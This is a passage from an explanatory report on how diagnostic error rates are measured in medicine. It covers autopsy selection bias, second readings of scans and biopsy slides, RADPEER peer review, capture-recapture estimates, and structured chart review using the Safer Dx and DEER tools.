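These studies' results seem to conflict, perhaps because they measured two different things. Doctors' confidence in a diagnosis somewhat predicted whether it was correct, but their opinion on whether an autopsy would be useful predicted very little, perhaps because it depended on other things. In Bergen, Norway, doctors rated an autopsy as "essential" in only 45% of the cases they had called uncertain. AHRQ concludes that clinicians cannot reliably predict which autopsies will be revealing. Shojania and Burton's wording,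 that clinicians have "only a modest ability" to do so, fits the evidence better.

The clearest figures on confidence come from Leiden University Hospital in the Netherlands in 1984. The first three columns below come from Shojania and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from those three. The error counts are fractional because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Doctors' rating | Cases | Share with a major error | Errors | Share of all errors |
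| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 185 | 4% | 7.4 | 19% |
| Probable | 54 | 15% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Uncertain | 50 | 46% | 23.0 | 60% |
| All | 289 | 13% | 38.5 | 100% |

If the hospital had checked only the uncertain cases, it would have found an error rate of 46%, more than three times the overall 13%, and missed 40% of the errors. Dividing the 23 errors it found by all 289 cases would have given a rate of 8%, which is too low. Checking the probable cases as well would have raised the share of errors found to 81%. The remaining 19% were in diagnoses the doctors had been certain of, so checking only the cases they doubted would have missed them.

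Doctors understandably prefer to investigate the puzzling cases. At Leiden's rates, a hospital must check about two cases with an uncertain diagnosis, or 25 with a certain one, to find one error. The cases with a certain diagnosis matter mainly because there are so many of them.

Leiden's 289 "cases" are probably diagnoses rather than patients, because the hospital's series contained only 133 autopsies. Shojania and colleagues give a major error rate of 41% for those autopsies, or about 55 patients, which is more than the 38 or 39 errors in the table. The studies may have counted differently, but some of the gap could come from diseases that nobody had considered, since doctors can't rate their confidence in a diagnosis they never made.

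### Whether more autopsies find more errors

*Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit* (Marcoen, Blot and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 42 studies of adults who died in intensive care, with 6,305 autopsies. Class I errors appeared in 6.5% of autopsies, with no change over time, and major errors in 19.3%. Studies with higher autopsy rates reported lower error rates. Marcoen and colleagues conclude that a higher autopsy rate does not reveal more major errors, and that the data support letting clinicians choose which patients to autopsy instead of autopsying routinely.

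The first part of that conclusion doesn't follow from the result. Marcoen and colleagues calculated each study's error rate as the share of autopsied patients whose doctors had missed a diagnosis, so the rate can fall while the total number of errors found rises. If a hospital doubles its autopsies, it will find more errors unless the rate per autopsy drops by at least half.

In the three intensive care units that Shojania's team compared, the number of patients per 100 deaths found to have an important missed diagnosis rose with the autopsy rate. The British unit performed eight autopsies per 100 deaths and found an important missed diagnosis in 39% of those autopsies, or about three patients. The same calculation gives 17 patients for the French unit and 24 for the Belgian one, eight times the British figure. The autopsy rate can't explain the whole difference, because the hospitals and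 their patients also differed.

Figures from a single unit in Brussels avoid that problem. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit* reports an autopsy rate of 53.3%, almost 20% higher than the unit's rate in 2004–2005. Autopsies revealed a discrepancy in 23.1% of cases, compared with 21% in the earlier period. The additional autopsies therefore seem to have revealed discrepancies about as often as the rest, though only 2.3% of the autopsies revealed a Class I error.

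The Edinburgh studies support Marcoen and colleagues better. In 1975–77 the hospitals autopsied 25% of patients who died and found major errors in 38% of the autopsies, or 9.5 errors per 100 deaths. The hospital studied in 1978 autopsied 64% and found major errors in 15%, or 9.6 per 100 deaths. Its autopsy rate was more than twice as high, yet it found almost no more errors per death. The 1978 hospital may simply have been better at diagnosis than the group as a whole, but the comparison suggests that doctors are sometimes good at choosing which deaths to autopsy.

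Selection may not fully explain why error rates are lower where autopsy rates are higher. Burn and trauma units had fewer errors than medical units, and Marcoen and colleagues suggest that these units' higher autopsy rates could be the reason. But the cause of death may also be easier to recognise after a severe injury, in which case the units would have low error rates however many patients they autopsied.

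Whether clinicians should choose the cases depends on what the autopsies are for. If a hospital can afford 20 autopsies a year and wants to find as many errors as possible, it should probably start with the patients who puzzled their doctors. To measure how often its doctors are wrong, it also needs to autopsy some of the other patients, ideally a random sample, because the puzzling cases alone won't reveal the errors that doctors made with confidence.

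### The patients who survived

A hospital that autopsied every patient who died would still not know its rate of diagnostic error, because most patients leave hospital alive. AHRQ points out that the right denominator for judging diagnosis is all patients who received care in the period studied, although researchers commonly treat all deaths as the ideal one.

The error rate at autopsy can be much higher than the rate among all patients with a disease. Suppose 100 patients have a treatable infection. Doctors recognise it in 90 of them, and all 90 recover. They miss it in the other ten, of whom five recover anyway and five die. If pathologists autopsy all five, the error rate at autopsy is 100%, although doctors missed only 10% of the infections. The autopsies also reveal only half of the errors, because the other five misdiagnosed patients survived. Better treatment makes the distortion worse,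 since fewer correctly diagnosed patients die and reach autopsy.

In *Is necropsy a valid monitor of clinical diagnosis performance?* (1991), Saracci uses simple examples to warn against comparing hospitals by how often autopsies confirm the clinical diagnosis. He recommends sensitivity and specificity instead (specificity is the share of patients without a disease whom doctors correctly judge not to have it). But he adds that these measures can be severely distorted too when cases are not selected for autopsy at random.

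To calculate sensitivity for a disease, researchers need to know how many patients doctors diagnosed in life and how many they missed. AHRQ found only one autopsy study with any data on patients discharged alive during the same period. It then searched other research extensively and found suitable studies for just five conditions: pulmonary embolism, heart attack, appendicitis, tuberculosis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). Doctors did very well only with heart attacks, for which Shojania and colleagues estimate a sensitivity of 96–98%, and to a lesser extent with pulmonary embolism.

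Even those results overstate the doctors' accuracy. If a patient has chest pain and the doctor correctly rules out a heart attack, the study counts the case as a success, even if no one finds out what caused the pain.

Sensitivity also depends on the autopsy rate, because a missed disease counts only if somebody finds it. The 2005 paper shows how to correct for this, using a study of aortic dissection at a hospital with an autopsy rate of 14%. Doctors had diagnosed 77 cases in life, and autopsies revealed another six:

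apparent sensitivity = 77 / (77 + 6) = 93%

If the hospital had chosen patients for autopsy at random, the six cases would represent 6 / 0.14, or about 43 missed cases among all deaths. That is too many, because doctors do select puzzling cases to some extent. According to the team's model, such a hospital would find major errors in 26% of autopsies at a rate of 14%, but in only 10% if it autopsied everyone. Multiplying 43 by 0.10 / 0.26 gives about 16 missed cases:

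corrected sensitivity = 77 / (77 + 16) = about 82%

Doctors had apparently missed one dissection in 14, but the corrected figure is closer to one in six. In a smaller study from Pittsburgh, the same method lowered the sensitivity for dissection from 86% to 74%. Sensitivity for pulmonary embolism fell less, from 97% to either 91% or 94% (the paper gives both figures).

For tuberculosis in San Francisco, the sensitivity fell from 96% to 83%, with a plausible range of 42% to 91%. The range is wide because nobody knew the autopsy rate for the whole area, so the researchers had to try values between 3% and 17%. At such low rates, each case found at autopsy stands for many unseen ones, and a small change in the assumed rate greatly changes the result. Shojania and colleagues conclude that a hospital with an autopsy rate below 10% cannot reliably assess its diagnoses.

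The correction also assumes that missed dissections follow the same pattern as major errors in general, which nobody has shown. But it leaves out several kinds of error, because it counts every diagnosis made in life as correct, ignores delays, and excludes patients with missed dissections who died at home or in another hospital.

### Why autopsies became rare

Most hospitals are now below that 10%. Pathologists autopsied 19.1% of all people who died in the United States in 1972 and 7.4% in 2020, including forensic cases. In the UK, a survey of hospital autopsies in 2013 found an average rate of 0.69%, and nearly a quarter of the respondents had performed none.

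Average autopsy rates also obscure differences between hospitals. Shojania and colleagues cite a survey of Louisiana hospitals that found a mean autopsy rate of 5% but a median of 2%. In a single year, 63% of the hospitals performed no autopsies, so their doctors would have had no chance to learn of a missed diagnosis this way.

Besides doctors' faith in modern tests, AHRQ attributes the decline in autopsies to problems with reimbursement and to unfamiliarity with the procedure, especially among doctors in training. In some regions families have to pay for a non-forensic autopsy. Many doctors feel uncomfortable raising the subject with a grieving family, and Shojania and Burton think this discomfort comes from lack of practice.

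Some fears about autopsies seem exaggerated. Shojania and Burton found no reported malpractice case that began solely because an autopsy had revealed an unexpected error. In cases with autopsy evidence, courts usually cleared the doctors, and cared more about whether the doctors had met the standard of care than about whether the diagnosis was correct. An autopsy also doesn't usually interfere with a funeral, since pathologists can finish within one or two days and the incisions are hard to see.

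The decline in autopsies also sustains itself. Doctors who see few autopsies rarely learn of errors that only an autopsy would reveal, so their diagnoses seem reliable and they see less reason to request autopsies. Regulation no longer counteracts this. In 2019 Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, stopped requiring hospitals to try to obtain autopsies after unusual deaths and those of legal or educational interest.

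### Needle samples instead of a full autopsy

One partial substitute is minimally invasive tissue sampling, in which staff take small samples from the body with needles instead of opening it. The largest such programme for children is the Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS), which works in areas of Africa and South Asia where many young children die. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* (Leulseged, Bethencourt and colleagues, 2024) used its data to check doctors' diagnoses.

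CHAMPS staff approach the family within 24 hours of a child's death. If the family consents, the staff take tissue from the brain, lungs, liver and heart with biopsy needles, draw blood and spinal fluid, and swab the nose and rectum. Pathologists examine the tissue under a microscope, and laboratories test the samples for 126 pathogens. A panel of paediatricians, pathologists and other experts then decides on the causes of death, using these results, the clinical records and an interview with the family.

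The researchers analysed the deaths of 881 children aged one month to five years. They found a discrepancy in 39.5% of the deaths, and 82.3% of the errors were major. Doctors had recognised 82.2% of fatal diarrhoeal diseases but only 26% of non-infectious lung conditions, such as pneumonia caused by inhaling food or fluid. The count was fairly lenient because the researchers accepted any diagnosis in the records from the child's last illness that matched any of the panel's causes of death.

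CHAMPS has less selection bias than ordinary autopsy studies because a child's inclusion does not depend on a doctor being puzzled. It also includes children who die outside hospital, and about a quarter of those in the study had died at home after seeing a clinician. But some selection remains, because families can refuse and the researchers had to exclude 573 of the 1,454 children enrolled. Of these, 498 had no clinical records and 75 had died before reaching a health facility.

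Leulseged and colleagues cite earlier studies in which needle sampling agreed well with full autopsies in all age groups. The method should work best for infections, which spread through tissue and leave traces that laboratories can detect. It is less suited to localized damage that the needle may miss, such as a perforated stomach ulcer. The expert panels read the doctors' notes before deciding on a cause of death, so they could repeat the doctors' mistakes, just as a pathologist who has read the chart can.

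## Second readings of scans and tissue slides

Unlike an autopsy, a second reading of a scan or tissue slide can check a diagnosis while the patient is alive, because the second reader can look at exactly what the first one saw. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) describes how radiology became known for its errors in the 1950s, although other doctors were making similar ones. Radiologists' disagreements were unusually easy to measure because X-ray films were easier to re-examine than a patient's history or a physical examination.

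### Five readers and 1,256 chest films

In the 1940s the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which type of X-ray best detected tuberculosis in large groups of people. Researchers X-rayed about 1,200 people at one of its institutions four times in a row, using two small film formats, large paper negatives and the standard large celluloid film. Five radiologists and chest specialists met to agree on terms and then read each set independently. Two to three months after finishing, they read the celluloid films again.

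The study's statistician reported that the format mattered much less than the reader (Yerushalmy, 1947, *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*). On the same 1,256 celluloid films, one reader saw signs of tuberculosis in 56 and another in 100. Readers also disagreed with themselves. On his first reading, one reader missed 22% of the films he called positive on his second. He missed 24–30% of his positive cases on the other three formats, which would have looked like a weakness of those formats if he had not reread the standard film.

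Lysen writes that after Garland's follow-up report, *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949), researchers put disagreement between readers at about 30% and readers' disagreement with themselves at about 20%. These figures can't be shares of all films. In the 1947 data, all five readers agreed on 92% of the celluloid films, since most showed healthy lungs. A radiologist who reads 100 films, ten of them abnormal, and misses three of the ten is wrong on 3% of all the films but on 30% of the abnormal ones. Both percentages appear in the literature as "the error rate" of radiology.

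| Readers who called the film positive | Celluloid films |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,125 |
| One | 47 |
| Two | 23 |
| Three | 17 |
| Four | 17 |
| All five | 27 |

The Berkeley statistician Jerzy Neyman used counts like these to estimate how accurate the readers were without knowing who had tuberculosis. His model, in *Outline of Statistical Treatment of the Problem of Diagnosis* (1947), divides people into the healthy, the moderately affected and the heavily affected, and assumes that every reader recognises the heavily affected. The model suggests that a single reader would catch only about 54% of films showing moderate disease but would clear about 99% of healthy ones. Yerushalmy's figure for moderate disease was higher, about 72%, because his method left out some of the faintest cases.

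The obvious remedy was to have two people read every film. Yerushalmy found in 1950 that this reduced errors, but two British radiologists complained in 1955 that their country still neglected it. Lysen suggests that the cost deterred hospitals, and that radiologists did not want to share the work with cheaper readers who weren't physicians. The experiments also differed from ordinary practice. Doctors who read coal miners' films tended to remember the doubtful ones months later, so their second reading wasn't really independent of the first.

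Agreement is still imperfect. In Colombia, radiologists used a standard template to read chest X-rays of 278 young children who lived with tuberculosis patients. *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays* reports kappas of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.51 for the three readers' agreement with their own earlier readings.

### What the second reader knows

Researchers and hospitals use four main designs for a second reading, and each can distort the result in its own way.

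| Design | Procedure | Main distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind second reading | The second reader interprets the image without seeing the first report | The second reader's own mistakes also count as discrepancies |
| Review with the report visible | The reviewer looks at the image and the first report together | The report draws the reviewer towards agreement |
| Specialist re-reading | A specialist in that part of the body reads the image again | The cases are often difficult ones, and the specialist's opinion usually counts as the truth |
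| Panel consensus | Several readers vote, discuss the case or call in an arbitrator | The rule for combining opinions affects the answer |

Seeing the first report seems to make second readers much less likely to find major discrepancies. Health Imaging's *Reference ranges identified for discrepancy rates in adult CT studies* describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which reviewers who had seen the first report found major discrepancies in 2% of CT scans, while those who had not seen it found them in 12.1%.

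Reviewers who have seen the original report are probably more likely to agree with it, for several reasons. A report that describes a fracture draws attention to the fracture and away from the rest of the image. A report of a normal scan gives the reviewer less reason to search it closely. Many findings are also ambiguous, and a reviewer who could interpret a faint shadow either way can easily accept the colleague's interpretation, whereas a blind reader has to decide before seeing it.

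Blinding may not explain the whole sixfold difference, because the two groups of studies used different scans and readers. In a fairer comparison, radiologists in a Dutch breast-screening programme alternated monthly between blind and unblinded second reading from 2009 to 2011, covering 87,487 mammograms. They detected more cancers with blind reading but also recalled more healthy women. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, though its size may be much smaller than sixfold.

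Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured what a blind second reader adds. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second reading therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of recalls by 21%, and 530 of the additional women had further tests without a cancer diagnosis. These figures exclude cancers that both readers missed, some of which appear later as interval cancers.

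At a US trauma centre, reviewers who had seen the original reports still disagreed with 30% of them, though the disagreements changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. Such unblinded review has some advantages for treating patients, because the reviewer can check a specific statement and correct the report. It is much less useful for measuring errors, because a low discrepancy rate could mean either that the first readers were accurate or that the reviewers deferred to them.

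Panels avoid relying on one second reader, but they need a rule for combining their members' opinions. In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, a panel classified 9,723 children's chest X-rays. Under a rule that left out the second arbitrator's readings, 16.6% showed the type of pneumonia the study was counting. Including those readings, with no other change, raised the share to 21.3%, an increase of 455 images.

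### Why discrepancy rates range from 0.4% to 22%

*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covered 46 studies of second readings outside mammography and other screening. Rates of clinically significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The reviewers did not try to average the results because the studies differed so much.

Much of the range comes from the choice of cases. The 0.4% comes from neuroradiologists' review of 1,081 emergency head CTs, and the 22% from a children's hospital whose specialists reviewed 773 cases referred from elsewhere. Referred patients are more likely to have a complicated disease, and complicated scans contain more that the first reader could miss.

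Radiologists also find more discrepancies when they choose which scans need a second look. In two Norwegian studies where the first reader made that choice, the second reader made clinically important changes to 14% of abdominal CT reports and 9% of chest CT reports. When groups of radiologists reviewed 11,222 randomly selected examinations at a US centre, they wanted to change only 2.7% of the reports. The studies covered different body parts and used different methods, but the difference is consistent with selective verification. Like the doctors at Leiden who rated their certainty before an autopsy, radiologists probably have some idea of which diagnoses are doubtful.

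The measured error rate also depends on the reviewer's skill. In one study of CT scans read after hours, full members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of cases, while radiologists with a looser connection to the division found them in only 2.0%. Unless the two groups received very different scans, the less specialised reviewers were overlooking errors, and a hospital that used only them would have measured less than half the error rate that full members found.

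Some of the highest rates of disagreement come from specialists re-reading scans. AuntMinnie's *Second image interpretations change patient management* describes a review by Rosenkrantz and colleagues of 12,676 second interpretations, 32.2% of which differed from the first. When the two differed, the second was accurate in 90.5% of cases. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, specialists re-read 2,326 bone, joint and muscle scans from other hospitals and found clinically important differences in 26.2%. Pathology reports were available for 407 of the cases with the most important differences and supported the specialist in 82.0% of them.

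These checks against pathology matter because many studies use the specialist's opinion as the reference standard. Geijer and Geijer warn that this can inflate the discrepancy rate. If a specialist is right in 82% of disagreements, almost one in five of the first radiologist's "errors" may not be errors. The 82% applies only to patients who had tissue taken, many of them presumably suspected of having a tumour, so specialists may do better or worse on other scans.

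In one study, reading a third of all examinations twice took an estimated 20–25% of radiologists' working hours, and Geijer and Geijer conclude that double reading everything is probably not worth the effort. They suggest reserving it for high-risk examinations, or having specialists do more of the first readings. That makes sense for preventing errors, but double reading only high-risk examinations, like autopsying only puzzling cases, doesn't show how common errors are overall.

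### Pathologists and breast biopsies

Pathologists also disagree with one another, though radiologists often treat their reports as the truth. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015), 115 US pathologists read slides from 240 breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 cases, one slide per case, for a total of 6,900 readings. Three experts had already read every case independently and then agreed on a reference diagnosis.

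| Experts' diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Pathologists' diagnosis was less serious | Pathologists' diagnosis was more serious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no abnormal cells | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

Overall, the pathologists matched the experts in 75% of readings. Agreement would be higher in everyday practice, because the researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ. Pathologists rarely missed an invasive cancer, but they matched the experts on atypia less than half the time, so a woman's diagnosis in such cases can depend on who reads her slide.

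It is also unclear how many of the disagreements over atypia were mistakes. All three experts independently gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Their consensus is a reasonable standard, but it is an opinion about the same slides, and the study did not test it against what later happened to the women.

A second reader also can't correct an error that happened before the image or slide arrived. In the case of the woman who lost a breast after a biopsy mix-up, a second pathologist would probably have agreed that the slide showed cancer, because the tissue on it came from another patient who did have cancer.

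### Scoring colleagues with RADPEER

Many US radiology practices check their work with RADPEER, a scoring system run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). It is designed to fit into normal work. A radiologist who is reading a new scan often looks at an earlier one of the same area, and ACR's *RADPEER* page explains that this counts as a peer review if the radiologist also scores the earlier interpretation. ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines the scores:

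| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the interpretation |
| 2 | The reviewer disagrees, but the miss was understandable |
| 3 | The reviewer disagrees, and a radiologist should get this right most of the time |

Scores of 2 and 3 also carry a letter, "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" if it is likely to.

This method takes little time, but it has most of the weaknesses described above. The reviewer can see the first report. Only patients who have another scan of the same area can be included, so reviewers never check the scan of someone who went home with a false "normal" and didn't return. The new scan can also introduce hindsight bias. A small shadow from last year looks much more suspicious when this year's scan shows a tumour in the same place.

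Reviewers rarely report a disagreement. In a pilot programme described in *Radiology Peer Review at the Workstation*, reviewers scored randomly selected cases with a modified version of RADPEER and agreed with the earlier report in 99.1% of assessments. By comparison, two radiologists who independently read 3,763 general X-ray examinations for a quality programme disagreed significantly on 3%, according to Geijer and Geijer. It seems more likely that the pilot's reviewers let some discrepancies pass than that its radiologists were unusually good.

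When reviewers do find a discrepancy, they don't agree on how to score it. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) tested this with 25 cases from a hospital's quality database. The researchers removed the original reports and the radiologists' names, but described each discrepancy. Twenty-one specialist radiologists then scored the cases on the version of the scale then in use, which went up to 4. Their kappa was 0.11, barely better than chance and lower than the Utah and Colorado record reviewers' kappa for negligence. Grouping the scores by whether they would trigger further review raised kappa only to 0.20. In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists did not agree that there was a discrepancy.

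The test was harder than routine use because every case had already been flagged as discrepant. Reviewers would agree more often on a normal mix of scans, most of which are uncontroversial. But the flagged cases are the ones that can affect a radiologist's record, so poor agreement on them is a serious problem.

Radiologists can score discrepancies consistently under some conditions. In the musculoskeletal study, the specialists' kappa was 0.93 when they scored the differences between their reports and the original ones. They were probably judging how much two reports differed. RADPEER reviewers instead judge whether a colleague should have seen something, which requires an opinion about how difficult the scan was.

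### Meetings without scores

Partly because of these problems, many departments have moved from scored peer review to peer learning. Radiologists voluntarily submit interesting cases, including mistakes and good catches, to a colleague who removes the names and presents the useful cases at a meeting. *The Value of Peer Learning for Radiologists Across the Globe*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 53% of more than a thousand ACR members surveyed used peer learning, and that 97% of UK hospitals hold meetings of this kind. ACR has announced a successor to RADPEER that combines scored review with peer learning.

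The British rules strictly separate learning from monitoring. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a draft for consultation, forbids departments to use the meetings to track individual radiologists' error rates. Nobody may score or grade the errors, record the meetings or pass their records to an investigation. The same person may not be in charge of both the meetings and clinical governance, the hospital's formal oversight of its doctors. The referring doctor must still be told about an error that affects a patient, but through a separate process.

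The argument for this separation is that people hide mistakes when admitting them could damage their careers. That is plausible, and it fits the reluctance to report one's own errors that may have affected Schiff's survey of physicians. The direct evidence is weaker. RSNA quotes an internal survey in Toronto in which more than 80% of radiologists were very happy with peer learning, but being happy with it doesn't mean they disclose more errors or make fewer.

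Peer learning gives up measurement of the error rate. If one department submits 40 mistakes in a year and another submits ten, the first may be less accurate, more honest, or reviewing more old scans. Nobody can tell which, because the submitted cases are not a representative sample of each department's readings.

The loss is smaller than it sounds, because scores with a kappa of 0.11 were never a good measure of individual performance. A department that wants both candid discussion and a measured error rate can keep its learning meetings and separately have radiologists re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the original reports. This is compatible with the British draft, which assigns the monitoring of individual error rates to clinical governance and does not ban it.

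### Estimating what both readers missed

Even a blind second reading of every scan reveals only lesions that at least one reader saw. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many lesions both readers missed. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark.

Suppose one reader finds 40 lesions in a set of scans and another independently finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reader found 24 of the first reader's 40, or 60%. If that reader finds 60% of all lesions, the 30 must be 60% of the total:

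estimated total = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together the readers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different lesions, so the estimate implies that both missed four.

The calculation assumes that a lesion one reader misses is no harder than average for the other. That is rarely true, because some lesions are obvious and others are faint. Suppose the scans really contain 70 lesions. Twenty are obvious, and both readers find all of them. Of the 50 faint ones, the first reader finds 20 and the second finds ten, with four in common. The totals are again 40, 30 and 24, so the formula still gives 50. But the readers have missed 24 lesions between them, six times the formula's estimate of four.

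Readers of real scans also tend to miss the same findings, so capture-recapture underestimates how many they missed. Geijer and Geijer list a study of chest CTs from nine patients with 457 known lung nodules. Single readers found 64% of the nodules, and two readers together found 79%. If their misses had been unrelated, two readers would have found 87%. Capture-recapture applied to these percentages gives a total of about 382 nodules, which implies that the two readers missed about 21, when they actually missed about 96.

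False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five of the first reader's 40 lesions weren't real and the second reader did not mark them, the total should be 35 × 30 / 24, or about 44, not 50. Single readers can raise many false alarms. In Neyman's model, about 40 of the 47 celluloid films that only one reader called positive came from healthy people. Researchers should therefore confirm the findings before applying the formula, and treat the result as a minimum.

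Adding readers helps with faint lesions, because the pattern of agreement starts to show that some lesions are harder to see than others. Yerushalmy noticed that 21 people had positive readings from all five readers on all four formats, far more than he would expect if every lesion were equally hard to spot. Both he and Neyman therefore treated the obvious cases as a separate group. Two readers don't provide enough information to do this.

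If an image doesn't show a lesion, extra readers won't find it, and their agreement can make a wrong reading look correct. Four of Yerushalmy's five readers saw signs of tuberculosis on one person's celluloid film, but all five called the paper negative of the same chest clear. When radiologists later compared the images, they agreed that the signs were real and blamed the miss on the paper negative or the patient's position.

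## Structured review of patient records

A second reader of a scan can check only the scan. Doctors also make errors when they take a history, choose tests or decide what a result means, and finding those errors requires reading the whole patient record. Researchers usually start by selecting records, either at random or with a trigger. A trigger is a pattern, such as an unplanned return visit, that marks a case for review. Trained clinicians then read these records and judge whether the treating doctors missed a diagnosis that the evidence available at the time supported.

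According to *Recommendations for using the Revised Safer Dx Instrument* (2019), earlier reviewers often based that judgement on subjective impressions and agreed poorly on whether there had been an error. Many researchers now use two checklists, the Safer Dx instrument to help decide whether an error occurred and the DEER taxonomy (Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research) to help describe where the diagnosis went wrong.

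### Two checklists and one record

The revised Safer Dx instrument consists of 13 items about the diagnostic process, which the reviewer rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first 12 items make the reviewer think about each part of the process before rating the 13th, which determines whether the case counts as an error. As Khan and colleagues explain, the first 12 ratings are not added up. The cut-off varies slightly between studies. A rating of 3 on the 13th item meant "unsure" in a recent Swiss study and "no error" in an American one.

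Dalal's *Final Chart Review Tool* (2024) adapts the instrument for hospital wards. It has 13 items and a separate verdict, all scored on a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint, and includes worked examples. In one, a woman in her seventies with dementia and a previous stroke came to hospital confused after a possible faint. Her family said she had lost consciousness for one to three minutes and her eyes had rolled back. A head CT was unremarkable, but her urine showed signs of infection, which the doctors suspected was causing her confusion. For the faint, they considered a vasovagal episode (a brief drop in heart rate and blood pressure), low blood pressure on standing and an abnormal heart rhythm. Neurologists recommended an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and the first reading showed no sign of epilepsy. The team treated her for a urinary infection and sent her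 home.

She returned the next day, still without a clear diagnosis, because her spouse could not look after her in that state. Neurologists looked at the same EEG again, decided it was more consistent with seizures, and recommended epilepsy drugs. The table lists some of the tool's items, rephrased as questions and applied to her record.

| Question | Evidence in the record |
| --- | --- |
| Did the history suggest a diagnosis that the team considered late or not at all? | The family's description fits a seizure, which was not among the first explanations for the faint |
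| Did anyone misinterpret test results? | The second reading of the EEG contradicted the first |
| Did the findings call for more or earlier tests? | Arguably, since a single routine EEG was the only test for seizures |
| Was the illness mostly typical of the final diagnosis? | Only partly, because dementia and infection can also cause confusion |

The reviewers concluded that the team had missed a seizure, and that the harm was moderate and probably preventable. They then used DEER to record what had gone wrong. The original taxonomy divides diagnosis into seven stages, from access to care through follow-up, and Dalal uses nine. Reviewers tick every failure that occurred and mark the significant ones. In this case they ticked failures in seven of the nine stages. For example, the doctors had given too little weight to part of the history, and the neurologists and the ward team had communicated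 poorly.

Such long lists are normal. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error. DEER is therefore good for finding where diagnosis tends to go wrong, but it can't show which single change would have prevented an error.

The original Safer Dx instrument had 11 questions and a final judgment on whether an error had occurred. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* reports a test of the instrument on 389 primary care records that earlier work had classified, 129 of which contained a known error. The instrument detected 71% of the errors and correctly classified 90% of the other records as error-free. Of the records it flagged, 78% contained an error.

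That last figure would be much lower in routine use, where errors are less common than in the test records, a third of which contained errors. Suppose a clinic reviews 1,000 records and 100 contain an error. At the same accuracy, the reviewer would find 71 of those 100 and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so more than half of the flagged records would be false alarms. A single reviewer can use this instrument to pick out cases for a closer look, but shouldn't make the final judgment.

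### Why estimates range from 0.7% to 18%

Andrew Auerbach, a hospital physician in San Francisco, led the largest study of diagnostic error in which physicians reviewed every record. *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults* (Colliver, 2024) describes how his team randomly sampled 2,428 adults who had died in hospital or moved to intensive care after admission to 29 US academic medical centres. Two trained physicians read each record, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 550 patients (23%), and judged that the errors had harmed 436 patients and contributed to 121 deaths. Delayed diagnoses were more common than missed ones.

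Those 436 patients are 18% of the sample. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) compares this with a meta-analysis of 22 studies of more ordinary hospital admissions, which put the rate of harmful diagnostic errors at only 0.7%. Two more recent studies found rates between these two.

| Records | Patients with a harmful error |
| --- | --- |
| 22 pooled studies of random or consecutive admissions | 0.7% |
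| General medical patients at one Boston hospital | 7.2% |
| General medical patients at five Swiss hospitals | 12% |
| Patients who died or moved to intensive care at 29 US centres | 18% |

Sampling explains part of the gap. The patients in Auerbach's study had all deteriorated badly, and a missed diagnosis is one of the reasons patients deteriorate. Brigham and Women's Hospital quotes the senior author, Jeffrey Schnipper, as saying that the study does not give the overall frequency of diagnostic errors in hospitals.

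The Boston rate is ten times the pooled one, and sampling can't easily explain the difference. Dalal's team deliberately included many high-risk patients among the 675 cases it reviewed, but it then weighted the results to represent all 9,147 eligible cases. General medical patients are probably harder to diagnose than the surgical and obstetric patients in many of the pooled studies, but a tenfold difference seems too large for that alone to explain.

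The definition of an error also differed. In the pooled studies, reviewers had to find an injury caused by medical care and then assign it to one of five to eleven categories, such as surgery, medication or diagnosis. If a missed infection led to a complication after an operation, a reviewer could put the case under surgery. The choice of category accounted for 49% of the variation between the studies, more than the judgement about whether care had caused an injury (31%) or the initial selection of records (19%).

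Definitions matter just as much within a single disease. In *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis*, Kwok, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found error rates in adults from 0.6% to 86.2%. The highest figure is the share of cases that emergency medical crews failed to recognise. Recognising sepsis in an emergency call is often much harder than diagnosing it on a ward with blood tests.

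Reviewers also differed in how thoroughly they searched. In nearly all the pooled studies, nurses screened the records for warning signs, and physicians read only the records with at least one. Dalal's team had two clinicians read every selected record, sent borderline cases to a panel of five others and used information from up to 90 days after admission. Newman-Toker suggests that Dalal's team may have found more errors because they "looked harder".

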